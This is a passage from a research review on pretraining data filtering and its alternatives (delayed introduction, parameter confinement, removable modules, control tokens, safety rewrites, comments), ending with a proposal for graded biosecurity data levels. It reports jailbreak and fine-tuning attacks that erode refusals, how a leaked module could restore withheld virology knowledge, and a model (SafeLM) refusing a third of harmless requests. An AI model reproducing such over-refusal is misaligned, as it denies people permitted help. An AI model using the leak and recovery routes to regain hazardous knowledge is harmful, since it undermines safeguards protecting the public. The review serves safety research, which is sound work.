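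With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% complied least often with harmful requests, and the model trained only on safe text complied most. After further training on school mathematics, the model that started at 20% held up best. When the researchers steered the output by discarding continuations that the model associated with a warning tag, starting at 0% worked best, presumably because the model had more time to learn what the tag meant. Against optimised jailbreak prompts, however, the steered models that started at 20% or 60% did better.

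The researchers tested whether models comply with harmful requests and didn't measure hazardous knowledge, so these results don't show that filtering weapons knowledge backfires. A model that has never seen harmful text may comply with a request but lack the knowledge to give a dangerous answer.

Their closest test of knowledge is a set of ordinary trivia questions. The model that started on the treated text at 0% of training answered 12.7% correctly, compared with 10.0% for a start at 20%, 5.8% for a start at 60%, and 6.0% for safe text only. But an earlier start also meant more of the treated text, since 480 billion tokens of training remained after a start at 20% and 240 billion after a start at 60%. The researchers argue that timing matters in its own right, because safety didn't rise steadily with quantity. The trivia scores roughly did, so quantity may explain most of the difference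 in knowledge.

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns et al., 2026) suggests that uneven training schedules may help a model represent different things separately, which would make later safety training more precise. A tier of hazardous documents introduced late might therefore be easier to remove. But the finding concerns how robustly models follow rules, and whether it also holds for knowledge would need a separate test.

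### How confinement works

Confinement includes hazardous documents throughout training but restricts which parameters they can change. Cloud and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2024 called gradient routing, which blocks part of the gradient depending on the document's label.

The version by Shilov and colleagues is simpler. Before training, the developer sets aside a few parameters in every layer of the network as removable. The rest are shared. Write $\theta_S$ for the shared parameters and $\theta_R$ for the removable ones. Ignoring the details of the optimiser, a document $d$ changes them by

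$$\Delta\theta_S=-\eta\,a(d)\,\nabla_{S}\,\ell(d,\theta),\qquad \Delta\theta_R=-\eta\,b(d)\,\nabla_{R}\,\ell(d,\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. So each document has two weights instead of one, and its label sets both of them.

| Label | Shared weight $a(d)$ | Removable weight $b(d)$ | Removable parameters while reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently hazardous | 0 | 1 | On |
| Uncertain | 1 | 1 | On |
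| Confidently harmless | 1 | 0 | Off |

Binary exclusion sets both weights to 0 for a hazardous document. This method still trains the model on the document, but updates only the removable parameters. Turning those parameters off for some of the harmless text trains the shared parameters to work without them. After training, the developer sets the removable parameters to zero to produce the public model.

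The middle of the method's three treatments is for documents whose label is uncertain, not for moderately hazardous ones. This is a sensible use of classifier confidence because the method can cope with uncertain labels. Once labelled documents have made the removable parameters good at a subject, unlabelled documents on the same subject mostly change those parameters too, an effect Cloud and colleagues called absorption. Shilov and colleagues found evidence for it in a trained model. They switched off all the blocking, measured how strongly each kind of text pulled on each set of parameters, and found that text from the forget domain pulled mostly on the removable ones.

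The 2024 version blocked the gradient as it passed back through the network, which also disturbed the updates of parameters it wasn't meant to affect. Shilov and colleagues let the gradient through and discard only the final changes to the shared parameters. In their main test, the older version finished training with losses roughly equal to those of a filtered model 20% of the way through its training.

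### Removing biology from Wikipedia

That test used English Wikipedia, with biology (3.7% of the tokens) as the forget domain. Shilov and colleagues trained models of 254 million parameters and set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer. They compared confinement with two filters. The narrow filter removed articles labelled as biology, and the wide filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

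They converted each model's loss into a compute penalty, the share of training compute that an unfiltered model could skip and still reach the same loss. A penalty of 95% means the model does no better than an unfiltered one trained with 5% of the compute.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring sciences | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Wide filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
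| Confinement | 99% | 38% | 5% |

(The negative penalties arise because the filtered models spent the freed computation on other articles.)

Confinement removed the most biology and did much less damage to neighbouring sciences than the wide filter. The case for it over the narrow filter is weaker. It removed four points more biology but raised the penalty on neighbouring sciences, which a graded scheme is supposed to protect, from 7% to 38%. Shilov and colleagues prefer to compare models at the same loss on the retain domain, using checkpoints from during training, and confinement does better by that measure. But a developer can release the finished narrow-filter model, which is better at medicine and chemistry and nearly as weak at biology.

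The removal was about as durable as filtering. The confined model reached the unfiltered model's level after further training on 92 million tokens of biology, the same number as the model trained with the wide filter. The model trained with the narrow filter took 85 million, and a model treated with an unlearning method took only 13 million.

However, stricter confinement makes the public model safer but the full model less useful. A trusted biologist would have gained almost nothing from Shilov and colleagues' first full model. Before they removed anything, it had an 85% penalty on biology, because biology text had updated so few of its parameters. They then set aside more units and let biology text change some of the shared layers too. This reduced the full model's penalty to 30%, but the public model's penalty also fell, to 88%.

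### Separate modules for separate subjects

Roland and colleagues deal with the shortage of capacity by adding new parameters. In a standard language model, each layer contains a block called an MLP, which transforms the signal passing through it. They keep this block as a core and add a small module beside it for each restricted subject. If $h$ is the input to the layer, the output is

$$h_{\text{out}}=E_{\text{core}}(h)+\sum_i m_i\,E_i(h),$$

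where $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$, and the switch $m_i$ is 1 when the module is on and 0 when it is off.

A batch of virology text runs through the shared core and the virology module. It always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiments). Ordinary text always updates the core, sometimes with a random module switched on so that the core works with or without a module. When the model is deployed, the developer switches on only the modules that the user is cleared for.

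The share of virology batches that may update the core can be adjusted. When the researchers varied this share on the children's stories, blocking all such updates gave a compute ratio of 0.88 on categories whose module was on and 0.69 on categories whose module was off. Allowing all of them raised the ratios to 1.04 and 0.89. Shilov and colleagues found the same trade-off with biology.

At a moderate setting, the modular model nearly matched a set of separately filtered ones:

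| Compute ratio on stories | Modules | Filtering | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary categories | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Extra category the user may access | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Withheld categories | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Withheld categories, after brief further training | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

The ratios are as high as 0.77 and 0.78, even for categories a model is not supposed to know, because predicting a children's story mostly takes ordinary English. The filtered models never saw these categories and still scored 0.78, so a method can't be expected to score much lower here without damaging the model's general abilities.

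For the four real subjects, Roland and colleagues trained 800-million-parameter models on about 16 billion tokens, with each subject making up 0.25% of the data. The modular model again came close to separately filtered ones on both kept and removed subjects. They also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and compared them on virology. Larger models fell further behind the baseline on subjects they lacked and regained less from further training, but they stayed close to the baseline on subjects they kept. The researchers suspect that small models improve on specialist text mostly through general language skill, while large models learn more facts that they can't get from other text.

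That trend is encouraging, but each result at 2 and 5 billion parameters comes from a single run. The researchers measured loss rather than correct answers, and their test of recovery used only half a million tokens. They expect more intensive retraining to recover part of the knowledge, as it does with filtered models.

The researchers also tried adding the subjects late, by training low-rank adapters (small sets of extra parameters) on top of a frozen model that had seen only ordinary text. With one subject at a time, this simpler method did about as well as modules. Unlike modules, though, adapters interfered with each other when several were switched on at once. Four independent modules allow 16 combinations, so a virologist and a security researcher could each get a different version of the same model.

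A developer can also turn a module partly on. When Roland and colleagues raised a module's strength from 0 to 1, the model's ability in that subject rose to the baseline level and its other abilities did not change. This gives developers a graded control they can adjust after training, which a loss weight does not. But lowering the strength weakens everything in the module, the mildly hazardous material as well as the severe. To grade by hazard, a developer would need one module for moderately hazardous virology and another for the most hazardous.

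Nobody in these studies gave severity tiers their own modules. The modules stood for subjects, which are easier to tell apart than two tiers of the same subject. In the story test, the method still worked with 20 modules, though it separated the categories somewhat less well than with four. Severity tiers within virology would share far more vocabulary and background knowledge than those story categories, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when abilities overlap this much.

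### When the labels are wrong

Confinement has its clearest advantage over deletion when a classifier misses hazardous documents. A document that a filter misses stays in the corpus at full weight, but with confinement the removable parameters may still absorb much of what the model learns from it.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabelled text leaks into shared parameters by removing Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was equivalent to less than 1% of the unlabelled text. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. But Spanish is about as easy to tell from English as any forget domain could be from the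 rest of the training data. Unlabelled virology text might leak much more into the parameters that hold general biology.

Roland and colleagues ran a more realistic test on their four subjects, using a 400-million-parameter model and hiding half of all the labels. Filtering had to treat unlabelled text as ordinary, and both the filtered model and the model with adapters reached a compute ratio of 0.85 on the withheld subjects. The modular model reached only 0.60, but did slightly worse on ordinary text (0.96, compared with 0.99 for filtering). To get this result, the researchers had to make the modules much smaller than in their other experiments.

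Both tests hid labels regardless of what the documents were like, which makes the missing labels easier to handle than a real classifier's mistakes. A real classifier tends to miss documents that don't look like its training examples, such as the thesis chapter in the invented corpus. Absorption depends on a missed document resembling the labelled ones, so it may fail for the documents the classifier is most likely to miss. A better test would withhold labels from the documents that a real classifier misses.

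Confinement can also limit the harm when a classifier mistakenly labels a document, such as a vaccine trial, as hazardous. Strict confinement withholds the document only from the public model, rather than from everyone as deletion does. Trusted users can still benefit from it if the removable parameters have enough capacity to learn it well.

### Access, cost and leaks

Deletion, delay and confinement all aim to give the public a model without the hazardous tier, but they differ in what a trusted scientist can use. With deletion, the scientist has no model that learned the tier unless the developer trains another one. With delay, the scientist can use a full model that has learned the tier about as well as if its documents had been included from the start. Confinement can work nearly as well for the scientist, but only if the developer gives the tier enough capacity and accepts some mixing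 with the shared parameters.

The methods also differ in how much training and storage they need. Roland and colleagues needed five training runs to offer five combinations of subjects by filtering, but only one run with modules. Each module in their 800-million-parameter model had 49 million parameters, so four modules added about a quarter to the parameters the developer has to store, though a user with one subject switched on uses only one module. Introducing the hazardous documents late takes little extra training, but the developer has to store and run a second full model, which is wasteful if only a few hundred virologists use it. Shilov and colleagues estimate that their own method reduces training efficiency on general knowledge by 5% or 6%.

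Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training that teaches a model to hold conversations and refuse requests would strengthen or erode the separation. A developer who instead introduces the hazardous documents late can at least train the public and full models separately, since they are different files.

For models that a company hosts itself, O'Brien and colleagues suggest an arrangement that needs no second set of parameters. The company filters the tier out of pretraining and gives trusted users' sessions access to a database of dual-use documents. Their filtered models could use such information when it was in their context, so trusted users would get much of the benefit. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues argues that if a model has never learned virology, an attacker has to feed it perhaps millions of tokens of the subject, which uses computation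 every time. This helps against casual misuse, but less against a patient attacker with good sources.

Anthropic argues that controlling what knowledge a model contains protects better than refusals and screening. This is true of a public model whose hazardous parameters have been deleted, but less true of a hosted model whose modules are only switched off, because the knowledge is still on the company's servers. A mistake in the access system could switch on a module for the wrong user, and a thief who copied the whole model would get every module. Deletion avoids both problems because no copy of the model contains the hazardous tier.

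A leak would be worst for a developer who publishes the core and keeps the modules private, because each module works only with its own core, which anyone could already download. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a module file is about 100 megabytes for the 800-million-parameter model and about 700 for the 5-billion-parameter model. Anyone who obtained one could add it to the public model and restore the restricted subject with no further training, and the developer could not withdraw either part.

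## Tagging and rewriting documents instead of removing them

A developer can also change the text of a hazardous document, by adding a warning label or having another model rewrite it. Delay and confinement leave the text unchanged and control when a model learns from it, or where in the model the knowledge goes. Labels and rewrites mostly change what a model does with what it knows, and nearly all the evidence for them concerns behaviour. This makes them hard to compare with filtering, which removes documents so that the model won't learn what they contain.

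### How a control token works

Conditional training, the method that did best overall in the comparison by Korbak and colleagues, relies on two control tokens. An automatic scorer rates each sentence, and a "good" token goes before sentences that reach a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. The model trains on all of it, tokens included, and learns how text tends to continue after each one. If $x$ is a piece of text, the model in effect learns both halves of the mixture

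$$p(x)=p(\text{good})\,p(x\mid\text{good})+p(\text{bad})\,p(x\mid\text{bad}).$$

At inference, the developer starts the model's output with the good token so that it writes the kind of text that followed that token in training. Korbak and colleagues want to keep the bad text in the corpus because removing it reduces the model's ability and can make it less robust. But the model has still learned to write the bad text, so the protection lasts only while the developer controls the token.

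Google used control tokens to tag toxic text in the pretraining data of PaLM 2, a large language model from 2023. According to *Dolma* (2024), a paper about an open pretraining corpus, Google identified the toxic text with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier. Google did not report the threshold or the unit of text it scored, so outsiders could not reproduce the method.

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) gave a fuller account of a similar method in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. They split their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored them with the same classifier. Most samples scoring 0.5 or more got a label in plain English, such as "This is a toxic post", and most of those below 0.1 got a matching non-toxic label. Samples in between got no label. The researchers also left a tenth of the toxic samples unlabelled, so that the model would see toxic text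 both with and without a label.

They compared this with a filter that replaced the toxic samples, about 4% of the corpus, with non-toxic ones. They measured the chance that a model writes something toxic at least once in 25 continuations of a prompt. Averaged over four model configurations, filtering reduced that chance by 17%. Labelling reduced it by 61% when the researchers put the non-toxic label in front of every prompt. They attribute 54 percentage points of that reduction to the label in the prompt. The remaining 7% or so is less than the filter achieved, so training on labelled text did little by itself and mainly gave the developer a way to steer the model.

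Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA also tried numeric labels, such as "toxicity: 0.5", but they gave every sample above the upper cut-off the same number, even one that scored 0.8. A developer could instead train with one token for each severity tier and steer the model away from only the worst tier. Neither they nor Korbak and colleagues tested this.

### A different response for each grade

Maini and colleagues built a complete graded scheme on their safety score, which runs from 0 (safe) to 5 (least safe).

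| Text | Response |
|---|---|
| Grade 0 | Keep |
| Grades 1 to 3 | Rewrite with context and warnings |
| Grades 4 and 5 | Turn into dialogues that model a refusal, and turn those into moral lessons |
| Passages that the grading marks as unsafe | Insert a warning tag at random positions, up to 5% of the passage's length |

Minder and colleagues later used this project's classifier to grade a different web corpus, which gives a rough idea of the tiers' sizes. About 77% of documents scored 0, 21% scored 1, 2 or 3, and only 2% scored 4 or 5. Most of the text to be rewritten is therefore mild, and much of it would be included for swearing or a passing mention of politics.

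Maini and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to rewrite the documents. They gave it a randomly chosen prompt asking for a format such as a podcast script, a textbook chapter or a conversation between parent and child, generally for a middle-school audience. They also instructed it to keep the core ideas, explain why anything sensitive is sensitive, and make each sentence safe even out of context. Early prompts produced text that left out important details; asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud worked better. The finished collection has more than 100 billion tokens.

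One of the paper's examples rewrites the caption of a postcard showing the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, so that a parent explains to a child what lynching was and how it was connected to racism. This is a humane lesson for a model, but the part printed in the paper omits the place, the date and the number of victims, and it adds trees that the caption doesn't mention. If an example the researchers chose loses this much detail, a rewritten science paper could easily lose more.

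For grades 4 and 5, the model writes a dialogue in which someone makes a harmful request related to the original text. The assistant politely declines, explains why, and suggests an alternative if there is a sensible one. Another prompt turns these dialogues into articles like those on educational websites. Very little of the original's technical content is likely to survive either step, so in terms of knowledge, this method is close to deleting the document and replacing it with a different one.

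Tags have the opposite effect on knowledge, because a model can learn what the tag means only by training on unsafe passages. Maini and colleagues describe inserting the tag into segments that were graded unsafe in the raw data. Adding tags therefore seems to bring back some of the text that the rewrites and refusals were meant to replace.

### Steering away from the tag

The tag appears at random in unsafe passages and never in safe ones. After any text $y$, a model that has learned this pattern well should therefore give the tag $\tau$ a probability of roughly

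$$p(\tau\mid y)\approx 0.05\times P(\text{unsafe}\mid y).$$

A tag probability of 0.04 then means that the model assigns a probability of about 80% to the current passage being unsafe. The tag works as a classifier built into the model, and like other classifiers it measures confidence. It can't measure severity, because every unsafe passage carries the same tag.

Maini and colleagues use this probability in a decoding method called Safe Beam Search. Ordinary beam search writes a reply by keeping the few most probable partial replies and extending each by one token at a time. The safe version looks one token further ahead after each extension and reads off the probability of the tag. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities, then keeps the most probable of the rest. Here is an invented example in which each method keeps two of four candidates:

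| Candidate | Probability | Tag probability | Ordinary beam search | Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.040 | Keeps | Discards |
| B | 0.20 | 0.004 | Keeps | Keeps |
| C | 0.15 | 0.030 | Discards | Discards |
| D | 0.05 | 0.002 | Discards | Keeps |

The safe method ends up with D, which the model rates as a poor continuation, so steering can reduce quality. The rule also compares the candidates only with each other, so it would keep two of the four even if all had tag probabilities above 0.04, and discard two even if all were harmless. It makes harmful text less likely but doesn't rule it out. It also works only when the developer runs the model, since people who download the weights can choose their own decoding method.

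### What the ablation compares

Maini and colleagues tested the parts of the scheme by adding them one at a time to 1.7-billion-parameter models. They trained each model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, then trained it further on school mathematics. Such training can weaken a model's refusals even though it is harmless. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model complies with after this training, as classified by another model.

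| Pretraining data | Attack success | Average of nine general tests | Trivia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% |
| Grade 0 only | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| With rewrites | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% |
| With refusals | 25.1% | n/a | n/a |
| With moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% |
| With tags | about 8% | n/a | n/a |

The table doesn't show that grading beats removal in general, even though the model with the strictest filter did worst and the full scheme did best. It also doesn't support a claim as general as Maini and colleagues' conclusion that filtering for safety alone increases risk.

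Keeping only grade 0 is an extreme filter. On the corpus that Minder and colleagues graded, it would remove nearly a quarter of all documents, including pages with nothing worse than a mild insult. The ablation does not compare the full scheme with the obvious alternatives, which are removing only grades 4 and 5 or removing everything from grade 3 up. The five-point rise in attack success might not appear with a less strict cut-off.

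The later rows also add refusals and moral lessons, which demonstrate the behaviour that the test measures. A developer could add these to a binary-filtered corpus just as easily. A model trained on grade 0 text, refusals and moral lessons, with no rewrites, would show how much of the 20.0% depends on the milder treatment of grades 1 to 3. In the published sequence, rewrites account for about 10 points and the refusals and lessons for almost 14. Even the 10 points may not be due to keeping the original information, because the rewrites also add a lot of new educational prose full of warnings. A good control would add the same amount of similar prose written from harmless pages.

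Tagging changes even more at once, because the tagged model has tags in its pretraining text, tagged examples in its instruction training, and a decoding method that uses them. Maini and colleagues stress that introducing tags only after pretraining gave an attack success rate of about 30%, almost four times the 8% or so reached with tags in pretraining. But the late-tagged model was pretrained on raw data, whereas the early-tagged one also had the rewrites, refusals and lessons. It is fairer to compare each with a similar model without tags. Late tags lowered the rate from 38.8% to about 30%, and early tags lowered it from 20.0% to about 8%. Early tags still look better, but by much less than a factor of four.

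The model trained with rewrites answered slightly fewer trivia questions correctly than the one trained on grade 0 text alone. This is surprising because rewriting is supposed to preserve factual knowledge, and Maini and colleagues warn that training only on safe text risks losing a lot of factual coverage. The model with rewrites did better on MMLU, 28.7% against 27.1%, but guessing would score 25%. These results are at best weak evidence that rewrites preserve general facts, and no evidence about specialist science.

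### Compliance and knowledge

These attack success rates don't measure whether a model has learned anything dangerous. The judging model in *Safety Pretraining* is told to decide whether a reply clearly exhibits the harmful behaviour, but it isn't told to check the facts. A model that was never trained on a hazardous tier might invent an answer, and the judge could count that as a successful attack. A model trained with tags might refuse every request in the test even though it has learned the whole tier.

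For slurs or threats, compliance is the harm, so compliance is the right thing to measure. But for weapons knowledge, a model that readily gives a wrong answer may be much less dangerous than one that can give the right answer but normally refuses, because somebody may find a way around the refusal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, draws the same distinction between later safety training, which may only suppress what a model can do, and data filtering, which tries to prevent the model from learning it.

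Even so, tags may suit some dual-use knowledge. Rathi and Radford point out that developers care more here about what a model shows users than about what it could do underneath. A company that hosts a virology model could let vetted researchers use its full knowledge and steer everyone else away from tagged material. But Rathi and Radford still consider filtering safer for now, because the available safeguards for finished models aren't robust. They add that a developer could train filtered dual-use content back in fairly cheaply, while an adversary would find this quite expensive. Tagged content stays in the model, so neither would have to train it back in.

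### Comments instead of tags

The best comparison with removal so far comes from Minder and colleagues, who trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. They trained one model on untreated text and another with no training signal from documents graded 3 or higher. For the other models, they added short comments to those same documents and to an equal quantity of safer text. The comments average about 53 tokens and are first-person reflections on the document from the viewpoint of an assistant with a written set of values. The researchers prevented each comment from influencing the rest of the document, so the model still learned the original text as written.

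All the models with comments resisted jailbreaks better than both the untreated model and the filtered one. Because the researchers matched the data order and gave every model the same later training, this is better evidence than the earlier ablation that a milder response can beat removal on *behaviour*. (That later training used replies in the style of the comments, which could favour the models that already knew the style. When the researchers checked, this mattered a lot for some moral choices but much less for jailbreaks.)

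In a smaller experiment in the same study, Minder and colleagues kept the comments but stopped a 1.7-billion-parameter model from learning to predict the harmful documents themselves. It did hardly better than the untreated model on questions about the written values, and its resistance to jailbreaks improved only slightly. The comments seem to work best when the model also learns the text they are about. If that holds for technical hazards, a developer can't get the full benefit of the comments while keeping the model from learning the hazardous material.

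The better behaviour was also fragile. After further training on educational chemistry text, the models complied with 20% to 60% of direct harmful requests in one test, up from about 2%. The models that had seen comments throughout pretraining had no clear advantage. Mixing in a small amount of safety training brought the figure back to about 2% for all the models, but an attacker would have no reason to include it. Maini and colleagues, by contrast, found that their models stayed safe after mathematics training. The methods and the extra training both differ, so both results may be right, but it would be unwise to assume that behaviour taught in pretraining will last.

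Minder and colleagues also tested SafeLM, the model family from *Safety Pretraining*. It resisted jailbreaks better than their own small models but refused 33.2% of harmless requests, about twice as many as theirs. When they applied their own post-training to SafeLM's pretrained model instead, it refused 17.3%, but attacks succeeded more often. Some of SafeLM's apparent safety therefore came from refusing too much. Maini and colleagues had found no such over-refusal on their own sample of 300 harmless requests.

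A mistaken grade does more harm when it leads to a document being rewritten than when it only adds a comment. When Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 recheck 975 documents that the classifier had graded 5, it confirmed the grade for only 2.7% and considered 61% benign. Typical mistakes included source code and safety data sheets, which explain how to handle chemicals safely. Adding a comment to a data sheet wastes a few dozen tokens. The scheme in *Safety Pretraining* would turn the sheet into a lecture on why someone shouldn't have asked for the information, and the useful content would be lost.

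### What a rewrite of a technical hazard could keep

A rewrite of a racist account of a massacre can drop the racism and keep the dates, names and causes. With technical hazards, where the facts are often the problem, much less may be left to keep. Three of the four imagined documents show the difference:

| Document | What a rewrite could keep | What it would have to lose |
|---|---|---|
| News report of a chemical attack | The events, the victims, the emergency response, the legal aftermath | Very little |
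| Review of research on a family of viruses | The diseases they cause, how vaccines work, open questions | Findings that link particular changes to more dangerous traits |
| Methods paper on changing a virus's traits | The purpose of the research and the debate about its risks | The methods, which are most of the paper's value to a scientist |

Adding a warning to the methods paper wouldn't make it safer in this respect, because the model would still learn to predict the sentences that describe the method, along with the warning. Leaving out the method would remove the hazard, but that amounts to deleting the paper and keeping a summary. The summary might still be worth having, because it could teach a model that the field exists and why people worry about it. General users may need that information, and it gives an attacker little.

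The hard cases lie in between, where a rewrite removes some details and blurs others. Deciding which details matter takes the same expertise as grading the paper. An 8-billion-parameter model with a prompt about middle-school pupils is unlikely to have it. A more capable rewriter might refuse. When Minder and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to write test questions about their set of values, its safety filter blocked the eight questions on dangerous capabilities, and the researchers wrote those by hand.

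Rewriting a document can make a hazard worse if it fails to remove the dangerous information. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models use a fact much better after seeing it worded in several ways. If a developer turns one paper into a podcast, a textbook chapter and a conversation without removing the dangerous finding, the model sees three wordings of it instead of one.

A developer could check whether rewriting separates the hazardous finding from the useful science before training anything. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer proxy questions well when given the relevant passage. The same kind of model could therefore answer questions about the hazardous finding and questions about the useful science, with the original paper, with the rewrite and with no passage. A good rewrite would leave scores on the hazardous questions at their no-passage level and raise scores on the useful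 ones nearly as much as the original does. If the two sets of scores always rise and fall together, rewriting can't separate the knowledge, and the developer still has to choose how much of both to remove.

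## Graded levels for pathogen data

Rewriting, tagging and removal act on material that a developer has already collected, but data can also be graded earlier, when scientists produce it. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) for pathogen data, with access rules that get stricter at each level. The data are mostly viral genomes, proteins and laboratory measurements. The models the proposal concerns are mostly biological ones, which learn to predict DNA or protein sequences much as a language model learns to predict text.

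### The five levels

The level depends on what a model could be expected to learn from the data. Bloomfield and colleagues worry most about abilities that could help someone cause a pandemic, such as predicting which variants of a virus would spread more easily.

| Level | What a model could learn | Typical data | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | None of the things below | The vast majority of biological data | Anyone, with optional monitoring |
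| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Plain genome and protein sequences, protein structures | Users under managed access |
| BDL-2 | Host range, crossover between species, survival in the environment and evasion of diagnostics, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Sequences annotated with their function, laboratory measurements of these traits | Users with an accredited identity |
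| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to medical countermeasures, for families likely to infect humans | Annotated sequences, laboratory measurements, results from animal experiments | Users with approval for a specific use |
| BDL-4 | Transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion beyond that of known natural strains, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Annotated sequences and measurements for such variants | Users who pass a screening in advance |

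Higher levels cover virus families that are more dangerous to people and data that reveal more about how a virus behaves. Data about a single virus can therefore fall on several levels. The plain genome of a virus that infects humans is BDL-1, while measurements of how well its variants evade immunity are at least BDL-3. The names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the scales are unrelated, so work in a biosafety level 4 laboratory doesn't necessarily produce BDL-4 data.

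A scale like this gives a dry technical dataset a high level if it would teach a model something dangerous, which avoids the main fault of a scale based on offensiveness. It is still hard to apply. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise US policies on dual-use research for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated" to result from an experiment, a standard they consider too vague, but they use the same phrase to define all four restricted levels.

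The border between BDL-3 and BDL-4 is also unclear. The definition of BDL-4 requires an enhancement over natural strains, but its examples seem to include any laboratory measurement of transmissibility in a virus family with pandemic potential. The researchers call their data types preliminary and want an expert body to turn them into objective rules that name specific virus families, data types and quantities.

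### Access instead of deletion

Data stays available at every level, though a scientist who needs BDL-4 data must pass more checks. Each level adds to the checks of the one below. At BDL-1, the provider records who downloads what and why, limits the download rate and watches for unusual behaviour. BDL-2 adds hardware security keys and watermarks that help trace a leak.

At BDL-3 and above, scientists would bring their code to a trusted research environment, a secure computing system that keeps the data inside and releases only results that pass a check. For the most hazardous data, Bloomfield and colleagues would also bar scientists from removing the weights of any model they train there. Health researchers already use such environments for patient records, though not for large AI training runs. Some of the other tools are less mature. Watermarks don't reliably survive editing, and Bloomfield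 and colleagues concede that hiding data from everyone throughout a research project may be impossible.

For most AI developers, restricting access to the data would have much the same effect as deleting it, because a web crawl doesn't collect data behind a login. But an access rule would also apply to developers who don't filter anything, and those who do filter wouldn't have to judge the hazard themselves. Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers behind the levels, told Axios for *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data are risky, so some developers make their best guess and leave out viral data. The levels cover datasets rather than prose, so developers would still need a text filter to keep papers that describe the same results out of a language model's training data.

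The restrictions would apply only to newly created data, since nobody can withdraw what is already on the web. They would therefore not cover most sequences of known viruses, which are already public. The controls could do more about data that laboratories have not yet produced, especially functional data, which are measurements that link a virus's genes to its behaviour.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose that an independent Pathogen Data Board write the rules in the United States. A scientist would classify a dataset before starting to collect it, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, with a right of appeal. They include the deadline because committees at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data. Unlike much of US biosafety policy, the rules would also apply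 to privately funded scientists.

*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia academic, describes a related framework that grades biological AI tools instead of data. The framework, from the biosecurity organisation NTI|bio, has four risk levels. The checks on a user depend on the tool's risk and on whether the user gets the model itself or only sends it queries. The academic likes the framework but doubts that universities will follow it, because promotion committees reward open publication and hosting a controlled service costs money for years. Both problems seem likely to affect graded levels for data as well.

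### The evidence from ESM3 and Evo 2

The case for the levels rests largely on two biological models whose developers deliberately left out viral data. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, excluding viral proteins from the training data of ESM3, a generative model of proteins, noticeably lowered its scores on virus-related tests. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, an article on governing biological models, describes Evo 2, a DNA model trained on about 9 trillion base pairs (the units of the genetic sequence). Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the model then did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans.

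Some of the researchers behind the levels later trained Evo 2 further on human-infecting viruses. The model improved at predicting the genomes of other human viruses that they had held back, and which variants of SARS-CoV-2 escape immunity. These results lack a control, though. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done if its developers had included the viruses from the start.

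This evidence all concerns plain sequences, which belong to BDL-1, the mildest restricted level. None of the experiments removed functional data, which are subject to the strictest controls. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that functional data matter most because cells and organisms are so complex and noisy that a genome alone is a poor guide to a virus's behavior. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, describes the shortage of functional data as a current barrier to more capable models. Functional data are also easier to control because few good collections exist. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a post about a US National Academies report, describes high-quality datasets as scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

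But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the levels will need revision if models can generalise well enough from large amounts of sequence data. Several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. Their evidence also shows that Evo 2 got better at predicting immune escape, an ability they associate with BDL-3 data, after further training on sequences that their scheme would put at BDL-1. If sequences alone can teach a model that much, BDL-1, the lowest level with restrictions, may contain some of the data most useful to an attacker.

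### Removing viruses from a protein model

Bloomfield and colleagues called for systematic tests of what a model loses when particular datasets are left out. Maiwald and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, ran one on protein language models. (Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook worked on both papers.)

A protein is a chain of amino acids. During training, the researchers hid some of the amino acids in each protein, and the model learned to predict them from the rest. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, an existing model family. The training data came from a public collection of about 50 million proteins. They then trained more models on versions of the collection with different sets of viral proteins removed.

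They call these nested sets exclusion tiers and number them from the widest, so a *higher* number means that the filter removes less.

| Exclusion tier | What the filter removes | Entries removed | Share of the collection | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% | 8M to 3B |
| 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% | 8M to 3B |
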